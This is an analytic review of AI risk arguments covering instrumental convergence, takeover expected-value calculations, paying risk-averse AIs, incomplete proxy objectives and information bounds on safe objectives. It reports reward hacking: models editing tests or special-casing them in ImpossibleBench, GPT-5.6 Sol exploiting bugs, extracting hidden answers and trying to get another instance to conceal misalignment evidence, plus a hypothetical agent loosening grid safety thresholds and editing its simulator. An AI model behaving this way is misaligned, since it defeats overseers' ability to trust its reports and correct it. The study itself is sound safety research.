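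Several published definitions of instrumental convergence state only Goal Realization, so someone who defends one of them still needs a separate argument for catastrophe. Showing that a system is misaligned isn't enough, because a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. For a catastrophe, the system has to assign far too little disvalue to people losing control, or value something else so highly that it outweighs that loss.

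The same gap appears in a dispute over whether AI will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues argued that AI systems will work for some people against others, and so come into serious conflict with people. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that nation-states also plan for the long term, favour some people over others and fight, but that anyone claiming nation-states will destroy humanity would still have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of those who control them. He says Cappelen and colleagues need a premise much stronger than instrumental convergence, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the agent's best way to get everything it wants, even if this destroys humanity. He grants that more capable agents may use more resources, but says that their goals may also become more varied, and could include avoiding violence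 or deferring to people.

The comparison with states is less reassuring than it looks, because states need their citizens' work and taxes, and most have neighbours strong enough to hurt them. An AI system that didn't need people and that nobody could stop would lack both reasons for restraint. A catastrophe also doesn't have to involve destruction. Cappelen and colleagues mention a scenario in which AI takes over world government but otherwise lets people flourish. If people could never reverse the takeover, they would have lost control permanently.

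### Ranking options by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to work out how much we can predict about an agent's pursuit of power without knowing its goals. He models the agent's situation as a decision tree. At some branching points the agent chooses the next branch, and at others chance determines it with fixed probabilities, until the path ends in an outcome. The agent has more power at a given point if it can bring about a wider set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) from there.

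Tarsney then imagines an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly drawn utility function. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, that every region of possible assignments has some chance of being drawn, and that the agent has no chance of valuing all outcomes equally. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

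Suppose this random agent chooses between two positions in a tree. A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. Each must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. The table gives his results for four ways of saying that position X confers more power than position Y.

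| X confers more power than Y if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | Strict |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and also lets the agent adjust each one slightly in any direction | Absolute |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others, once some outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and slight adjustments in any direction, once some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

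The first row covers survival. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery left to it is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and usually others too. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the second row, since they help with almost any aim, though Tarsney says this involves a good deal of idealisation. In the second row, the agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

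The third row gives a weaker result because extra options may not help the agent. Suppose Y leads to A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. X lets the agent choose between two lotteries, which give A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B in Y's lottery gives the first of these, so X offers the equivalent of Y plus an extra option. But the agent chooses X only if it prefers B to A, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either.

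Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so the first two definitions seldom rank them. The two that swap labels can rank some, but all four leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can solve the problem without more information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

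An agent that is easy to please might give three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. It can expect 1 if it rules out the bad outcome but only 5/6 if it makes one of the good outcomes more likely, so it prefers protection from the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It can expect 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it makes the good one more likely, so it prefers the power to bring about the good outcome. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to seek until we know how common each type is.

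This problem becomes less serious as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because neither agent could be in a better position than that. Expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than to that of one among many competitors, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet private life. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely that agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

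### Sharing a world

An agent can gain power in this sense without taking it from anyone. In one of Tarsney's examples, some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If they insisted on different toppings, each could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it.

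Turner has described a world in which two agents can't get in each other's way. The universe has two halves, with people in one and an AI system in the other. The people give the system a utility function, and after that neither half can affect the other. The system's total utility is the sum of the utility from each half. If the people's half contributes 40, and two policies would produce 10 and 25 in the system's own half, the totals are 50 and 65. The second policy is better by 15 whatever the people's half contributes. The system therefore gains nothing by seeking power over the people, even if it is extremely capable and its utility function is badly wrong.

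The people can still lose something if they wanted the system's half to contain flourishing lives, because a system with an incomplete objective could fill it with something worthless. But the system poses no threat to their own half. Turner assumes here that the system considers only what its actions cause, and he notes that other decision theories might lead it to make commitments that work like threats.

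He also describes two robots on opposite sides of a planet, one making paperclips and the other staples. They do not conflict until they have expanded far enough to need the same material. He concludes that the danger depends on the environment as well as the objective. He thinks a clever agent seeking power in a world with people will usually, but not necessarily, harm them.

Our world looks much more like the planet than like the divided universe. People and machines both need energy, land and metals. Because people can also switch machines off or build rivals, distance doesn't remove the conflict. A machine running a factory in the asteroid belt would use little that people need, but it would still have a reason to stop them from sending a shutdown command.

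The case for restraint is that fighting is wasteful and either side may lose. Suppose people and an AI system are competing for 100 units of resources, a fight would destroy 20, and the system has a 60 per cent chance of winning the rest. On average, fighting would leave the system with 48 units and people with 32. Any agreement that gives the system between 48 and 68 units is better for both than fighting. This is a reason to expect trade if each side values every unit equally and trusts the other to keep the agreement.

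But the terms get worse for people as the system gets stronger. If its chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it can expect 76 units from fighting, and people can expect 4. Both sides would still prefer an agreement, but people would keep at most 24 units. People would also have less to offer as machines did more of their work. Trade can therefore prevent a destructive war and still leave people with little control over the world. Whether that loss of control is a catastrophe depends partly on whether they could ever regain it.

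### When an attempt is worth the risk

An agent that seizes control may fail. If it gets utility s from the status quo, w from success and f from failure, an attempt with probability p of success has an expected utility of p × w + (1 − p) × f. This is better than the status quo only if

p > (s − f)/(w − f).

The table applies this to four invented cases.

| Agent's situation | Status quo | Success | Failure | Seizing control pays above |
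|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has most of what it wants | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Could gain a thousand times more | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Expects people to replace it soon | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Loses little if it fails | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 50% |

The first agent is cautious because it already has 90 per cent of the utility it could ever get. A bounded utility function gives no protection by itself. Dividing all of the second agent's utilities by 1,000 gives 0.001, 1 and 0, so its utility is now bounded by 1 as well. This doesn't change any of its choices, and it would still gamble on a 0.1 per cent chance.

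Many objectives would leave an agent in the second position. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one equally, could make far more from a planet than from anything people would let it have. An agent that wants one factory to run smoothly may already have nearly everything it can get, but it could be in the third position if people plan to close the factory.

### When it is worth the wait

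Seizing control also takes time, during which the agent may have to neglect its objective. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward at every step, but could earn nothing for 50 steps and 100 units at every step after that. With a discount factor γ, the total value of its present income is 1/(1 − γ). The alternative is worth γ^50 × 100/(1 − γ). It therefore pays to wait if

γ^50 × 100 > 1.

A small difference in patience can decide whether an agent invests in gaining control. At γ = 0.9, the left-hand side is about 0.5, so the agent keeps its present income. At γ = 0.95, it is about 7.7, so the agent accepts the delay. The agent breaks even at a γ of about 0.912.

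The risk of failure makes the test harder to pass. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, the agent at 0.95 would try only if its chance of success were at least 13 per cent, since 0.13 × 7.7 is about 1. The agent at 0.9 wouldn't try even if it were sure to succeed.

Short-term objectives therefore offer some protection, and an agent that cares only about its next 40 steps has no use for income that starts after step 50. But the protection depends on how long a takeover takes. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept a delay of up to 43 steps for the same hundredfold income. If it became capable enough to complete the takeover in 20 steps, the left-hand side would be about 12, and its impatience would no longer deter it. We also learn little from a limit in steps unless we know how much the agent can do in each one. A developer who wants a system to run a year-long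 project can't make it indifferent to next month without making it much less useful.

### Modest goals and extra certainty

More power can still be useful to an agent with a modest goal. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to check its count.

Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.999. Controlling the world would raise this to 0.999999, but a failed attempt would lead people to melt the paperclips, leaving it with 0. According to the formula, the agent should try only if its chance of success is above about 99.9 per cent. It might do better by buying a second camera. If the camera raised its confidence to 99.999 per cent, a takeover would be worthwhile only with at least that chance of success.

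The conclusion changes if the paperclips are safe on a shelf and people would leave them there after defeating the agent. Failure might then have a utility of 0.998, and the attempt would raise expected utility if its chance of success were above 50 per cent, because the agent would have as little to lose as to gain. A modest goal discourages a takeover only when failure would put the goal at risk, or when the attempt would reduce the agent's utility in some other way.

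So Bostrom is right that wanting little doesn't remove the reason to seek power. An agent that could take over without risking or losing anything might do so for a very small gain in certainty. Until then, a slight danger to its paperclips can be enough to deter it. These examples assume a maximiser. Satisficers, which are built to accept a result that is good enough, need separate treatment.

### Giving an agent something to lose

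Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes using this kind of caution deliberately. It suggests that companies train AI systems to value each additional unit of money or computing power less than the one before, and then pay the systems for their work. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to a coin toss for $100. It could still want paperclips, but it would risk losing its pay if it rebelled.

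Offering resources in exchange for cooperation wouldn't work well on its own with a risk-neutral system, which values each unit of resources equally. If the system had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe to make cooperation the better choice. Giving up that much would be terrible for people and would strengthen the system for a later takeover attempt. The system also might not believe the offer.

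Thornley and MacAskill recommend what economists call constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures how risk-averse it is. They use α = 0.01 as an example. Utility can never exceed 1, so a 50 per cent chance of a successful takeover is worth at most 0.5, however much the system would gain. Suppose it also thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

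0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. If it were 90 per cent sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. The sum of $394 is a present value, and Forethought calculates that about ten cents a day would cover it if the system discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year.

A system can maximise expected utility and satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms while preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, odd as that preference seems. It resembles the cautious agent in the first row of the table, because $394 gives it about 98 per cent of its maximum possible utility. An agent can therefore prefer more resources at every level of wealth and still have little reason to attempt a takeover.

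The degree of risk aversion does not have to be exact. With α = 0.000001, the system would behave almost risk-neutrally with $1,000 at stake, and buying its cooperation in the same situation would cost about $3.94 million. Thornley and MacAskill think a company could afford this, roughly $1,000 a day, for superintelligent work. But a system that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success instead of working for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

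If a system thinks it is more likely to succeed at a takeover than to be paid, no payment is large enough. With a 52 per cent chance of a successful takeover and a 51 per cent chance of payment, even an infinite sum would be worth only 0.51. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment may fail with extremely powerful systems, but they hope that people could first make deals with less powerful ones, paying them to reveal their misalignment or help with safety research. A system that accepts payment now could still rebel later if its chances improve, so the value of the deals depends on what people do with the time they gain.

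Risk aversion can also favour extreme actions. A system that valued only human welfare and was risk-averse about it might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a far worse future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining their proposal with the objective of maximising welfare without constraints. They also consider a system that wants to take over because this would make the long-run number of paperclips more predictable, which is close to Bostrom's point about certainty. They argue that a slightly higher payment would outweigh this reason.

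Training can produce some of the required behaviour. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and put it in the instructions of one copy of each model. They then trained a second copy, which did not see the description, to respond as the first did. They trained on 960 open-ended situations and kept menus of gambles with numerical probabilities only for testing.

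In one test question, the model has $70,000 and can take either an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. It loses the $70,000 if the gamble fails. A risk-neutral agent chooses the gamble with the larger prize, while an agent with α = 0.01 chooses the one with the better odds. The trained models did about as well on such questions as models that had been trained on the same format.

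The results varied more when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by hiding the decision in a longer piece of work or making the model act through a software tool. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on the original questions. But for the two Gemma models, the versions trained on the original questions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and refused favourable gambles in every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion.

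These tests used hypothetical choices and gave no model a real opportunity to gain power. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on small prizes and testing on larger ones, but acknowledge that an enormous gap remains between a $100,000 gamble and a chance to take over the world. Their plan also works only if payments motivate a system when it acts, and Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferences a model states in choice tests are not evidence that payments will do this.

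As a side effect, the training strengthened all four models' preference for immediate reward. Dhoot and colleagues found smaller or less consistent changes in the models' expressed attitudes to power, wealth and survival. Greater impatience would make a slow takeover less attractive, but it could also lead a system to steal a small sum now instead of waiting for its wages.

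## What happens when an objective is almost right

Step 5 is the claim that the objectives developers instil are not among the harmless exceptions. Those objectives are proxies for what people want, so they should match it much more closely than a random utility function would. But a close match may not be enough for safety if a very capable agent pursues the objective.

### Fragile value and extreme values

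Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that an objective can closely match human values and still produce a worthless future. He imagined a mind that values almost everything people do but never gets bored, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind might want the feelings that come with discovery and friendship without caring whether they are about anything real, so it would feel as if it had helped a friend without ever having done so. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this is possible. He concluded that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would make the future worthless, though he allowed that losing others would do less damage.

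Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximisers would not develop boredom on their own, even though exploring is useful for almost any goal. He expects them to explore only for as long as it served their goal, and then repeat the best thing they had found. He presents the thesis as a conclusion, and says that the full case for it relies on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts.

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of only some of the variables in the world will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the delivery robot's objective counts only minutes per parcel. The robot will drive as fast as the van can go, because driving carefully adds time and safety isn't part of the objective.

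Russell said "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines when his claim holds. An AI system that has to make 10,000 widgets may need to dominate the world's widget industry, but one that has to make 15 can simply run its factory well. However, output varies by chance. If the system's utility is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, its expected utility is

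−Var(w) − (E(w) − 15)².

A factory that averages exactly 15 with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4. If the system took control of its suppliers and reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, it would score −0.01. An ordinary target can therefore give the system the same reason to seek extra certainty as Bostrom's target of 32 paperclips does, and that reason has the same limits.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

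Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned Russell's observation into a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In the model, the world has L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. A shared limit, such as a budget of time or materials, prevents them all from rising together. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

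If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. In the model, two conditions must hold for true utility to fall below any given level. First, changing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before or is harder to produce. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, every incomplete proxy eventually becomes harmful, whatever optimisation algorithm the robot uses.

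Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Its proxy counts only revenue and engagement. By the time it has raised these to 5 each, diversity and well-being have fallen to 5 each, and the total is 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1, less than at the start. A company that checked only the early results would have concluded that its proxy worked.

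### Two goods and one budget

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between two goods, a and b. People's true utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the agent's proxy objective counts only a.

| a | b | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 99.999 | −2.3 |

Raising the proxy helps people until the split is even. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by about 1 per cent and true utility falls by 6.9. True utility has no lower bound, because ln b falls without limit as b approaches zero. An agent that cannot raise the proxy past 99 does much less harm than one that can gain the final unit. This is one reason researchers propose regularisation, which penalises an agent for moving too far from familiar behaviour.

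Adding logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying a by b, so no amount of a can make up for having no b. Yudkowsky's claim that one omission can destroy all value requires at least some human values to combine like this. If true utility were √a + √b instead, splitting 100 units evenly would give 14.1 and spending them all on a would give 10, so people would lose less than a third. His thought experiments make multiplication plausible for conscious experience but are less convincing for novelty, since repeating one excellent experience forever may be disappointing without being worthless.

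The conclusion also changes if something protects b or can replace it. If a law reserves 10 units for b, the worst split the agent can choose is 90/10, which gives a true utility of 6.8. If each unit of a can replace a fifth of a unit of b, true utility becomes ln a + ln(b + a/5). An even split then gives 8.0, and leaving no b still gives 7.6. If a and b need different resources, the agent gains nothing by reducing b.

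An objective that gives a good the wrong weight is usually much safer than one that omits it. Suppose true utility is ln a + ln b and an agent has 100 units to divide between a and b. If its proxy is 2 ln a + ln b, which gives a twice the correct weight, it chooses about 67 units of a and 33 of b, and true utility is 7.7, compared with a maximum of 7.8. An "almost right" objective can therefore do people very little harm or destroy everything they value.

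Small errors in how an objective weights things can still be serious in other settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an objective that gives slight credit for something useful only as a means. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for each delivery but needs 1,000 steps to make one, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy objective also gives it 5 points for every step it spends at its charging station, it will stay there permanently and deliver nothing. The bonus is only a twentieth of the reward for a delivery, but the robot can collect it at every step. The same mistake would be dangerous if the objective overvalued control over resources instead of charging.

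### Protecting what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility. If the robot in the two-good example starts with 20 units of a, 50 of b and 30 unused, it can safely raise a to 50, which increases true utility from 6.9 to 7.8. If all 100 units are already in use, it can't do anything. This remedy is difficult in practice because developers have to protect attributes they did not think to list. Researchers have tried to limit the robot's overall effect on the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

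The other remedy is for a person to inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a before anyone looks. In that case, the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up b only when it can put all the freed resources into a.

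With an efficient robot, the person should choose a proxy that counts whatever matters most at the moment. At 10 units of a and 90 of b, another unit of a is worth about nine times as much as another unit of b, so counting only a makes sense for a while. If the person checks after every 20 units the robot moves, they can stop it at an even split. If the robot moves 85 units between checks, it reaches 95 units of a and 5 of b, and true utility falls to 6.2, below where it started. So the robot must not change the world faster than people can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, though this means meeting the requirements of both.

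Regular inspection works only if the robot allows it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. A robot that counts only a can expect nearly 100 if nobody intervenes and 50 if the person stops it halfway, so it has a reason to prevent the inspection, by the same argument as in step 3. Regular inspection therefore requires a robot that is either too weak to interfere or designed to accept correction.

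### Systems that exploit flawed scores

There is good evidence that current systems exploit gaps between a score and what people want it to measure. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass the tests. In one task the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. They instructed the models to put the written specification first and not to change the tests, so any pass meant a model had violated the specification.

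GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of such tasks when they were based on repairs to real software and had one wrong expected value. It passed 54 per cent of the software tasks when the tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9 per cent of shorter programming puzzles with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that counted as equal to anything. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

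The same behaviour has made newer models hard to evaluate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In some attempts, the model exploited a bug or broke the task's rules. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

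Most known cases of an almost-right objective have done little harm. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Marklund and colleagues agree that most reported examples are like this, and that developers can usually correct the objective. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance, and they formalise this worry as a bound on the information a safe objective needs.

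In one hypothetical case, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns a high score for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This is the same trick as editing a unit test, but here it could lead to a catastrophic blackout. Correcting an objective after the first failure works well when people can notice and reverse the failure, but badly when they can't.

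METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. In incidents OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### Understanding an aim and having it

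Thorstad thinks that stories like Russell's cancer cure assume a system too crude to know what people mean. Drawing on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, he argues that language models understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. If a person asks such a model for more of a, it can infer that they also want to keep b, even if they don't mention it.

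MIRI replied that a system can understand values without having them. Yudkowsky writes similarly in *Value is Fragile* that human values will not "appear from nowhere" to overrule a paperclip maximiser's utility function. An agent that maximises one thing may know that people want something else, and use that knowledge only to predict when they will try to stop it.

*ImpossibleBench* provides some evidence for both sides. Honest code can't pass two contradictory tests, so GPT-5's 54 per cent cheating rate is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. It cheated even though it was instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. But on the shorter puzzles with contradictory tests, a similarly strict instruction reduced its cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The loosest instruction was to pass all the tests,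 so some of the cheating may have been an attempt to obey.

Zhong and colleagues also let models flag a faulty software task for human review, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A system that aimed only to pass tests would have ignored this option, because flagging a task gave up the chance to pass it. GPT-5 therefore doesn't look like a pure maximiser of test scores. Its understanding of what people wanted influenced its behaviour, but how much depended on the wording of the instructions and the options available.

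Thorstad is right that developers no longer have to write out everything people value, because a language model can infer much of it. But developers still train models on scores, and a model that understands people well may also be better at finding ways to score well on a flawed measure. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the GPT-4o that Thorstad questioned, yet METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model tested with the same standard set-up. This is evidence against the idea that understanding alone leads to good conduct, though METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. It does not show that the model would disempower anyone to pass a test.

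## How much information a safe objective would need

Few developers would expect a proxy to match exactly what people want, so step 5 depends partly on how close the match has to be. Marklund and colleagues measure closeness in bits of information. They argue that a highly capable agent could safely pursue a fixed consequentialist objective only if the designer put far more bits into the objective than anyone could supply.

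In their model, the designer's true reward function gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent follows whichever policy scores best on a proxy reward function, and its performance is the expected true reward of that policy.

The mutual information between the proxy and the true reward function is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. If eight true reward functions are equally likely and the proxy reveals which one the designer has, it carries 3 bits. If it only narrows the eight down to two, it carries 2 bits. Mutual information is one way to measure how well developers aim at a good utility function, which the earlier counts of utility functions left out.

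### Two baselines and a threshold

One baseline in the model is the best average performance of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Marklund and colleagues call this the contemporary value, because it is roughly what the designer had before deploying any AI. In their example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid, it is the value of the grid as people manage it now. Getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill, so an agent acting at random would leave the grid much as it was.

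The other baseline, the primordial value, is the value people get when a fully competent agent maximises a reward function unrelated to their preferences, such as an untrained network's scores. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero, since nearly all possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people. They expect the contemporary value to be much higher.

They then place a safety threshold somewhere in the gap and call any performance below it catastrophic. Suppose the contemporary value is 0.6, the primordial value is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5. An agent that brings the average down to 0.45 is catastrophic by this definition, even though people keep most of what they had. Extinction and loss of control are not part of the definition. It can also miss real disasters, because performance is an average. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of producing 0.7 and a 10 per cent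 chance of producing −1, the worst possible result, averages 0.53 and passes.

The same researchers have since changed their minds about the lower baseline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call a baseline of this kind problematic, because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve, which is not obvious. They replace it with the orthogonal value. This is the value of a sequence of states that is independent of the designer's preferences and follows the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The upper baseline becomes the value people get if nobody deploys the agent. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

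V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In a small grid world, the baseline value works out to about 7.8 and the orthogonal value to 0. Performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic because it loses at least half of the difference.

The main illustration is the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city from blocks. A very short program can fill the world with air or choose every block at random. Neither world will contain the player's city or the city this player would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value therefore represents losing what people have built, which is much better than what a malicious agent would do.

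The change of baseline doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, an outcome picked without regard to people's preferences has the same average value whether a superintelligent agent or a twelve-character program picked it.

### The toy case and Theorem 1

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, meaning the agent could bring it about. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable.

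This is equivalent to dividing all the outcomes at random into a million lists, then picking one list at random and making only its outcomes attainable. The agent will bring about the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward. Any list could be picked, so the agent is likely to be safe only if a safe outcome has the highest proxy reward on a large share of the lists.

An uninformed proxy ranks a safe outcome first on one list in 1,000. Raising this share to one half takes at least about 4 bits per list. Learning which outcomes are safe on one list reveals nothing about the others, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits in all.

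The toy case assumes a gap between the baselines. Only one attainable outcome in 1,000 is safe, but a much larger share of policies, say 60 per cent, lead to a safe outcome. An agent that picks a policy at random therefore usually reaches a safe outcome, while an agent that picks the attainable outcome with the highest random score almost always reaches an unsafe one.

Theorem 1 generalises the toy case. Let T be the safety threshold. Let B be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that people get when the agent maximises an unrelated reward function. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the designer's uncertainty allows. Let A be the greatest attainability of any outcome. If performance is at least T, then

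bits in the proxy about the true reward ≥ D(T‖B)/A,

where

D(T‖B) = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much information it takes to raise a success rate from B to T. Dividing D by A scales it by the number of alternatives the designer has to prepare for. Marklund and colleagues compare the result to a contingency plan. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer would have to name about a million of them to expect one to be attainable.

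The half standard deviation allows for negative rewards and makes the general bound looser. In the toy case it would raise B from 0.001 to about 0.017, so the theorem would guarantee only 2 bits per list instead of 4.

### How large the bound is

With T = 0.5 and B = 0.001, D is 3.98 bits. If A is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 3.98 million bits, or about half a megabyte. If A is one in a billion, it needs about half a gigabyte. The table gives the bound for other values of B, with T still at 0.5.

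| B | D | A = 1 in 1,000 | A = 1 in 1 million | A = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 92 bytes | 92 kilobytes | 92 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 3.98 bits | 498 bytes | 498 kilobytes | 498 megabytes |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.97 bits | 1.1 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 18.9 bits | 2.4 kilobytes | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes |

These amounts would be easy to store but could take people years to supply. A yes-or-no comparison between two outcomes carries at most 1 bit about what the designer wants. Someone who made a comparison every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need at least five and a half years to supply 4 million bits, and about 5,500 years to supply 4 billion. One person could therefore supply 4 million bits, and a large company could supply 4 billion.

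Marklund and colleagues consider much larger amounts of information. In the coding-agent example, they suggest that specifying the full record of one outcome might take terabytes. A contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes would then need millions or billions of terabytes, which they reasonably call prohibitive.

But the bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designer can pick one out with about 10 bits, however long its full description is. For D alone to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, B would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

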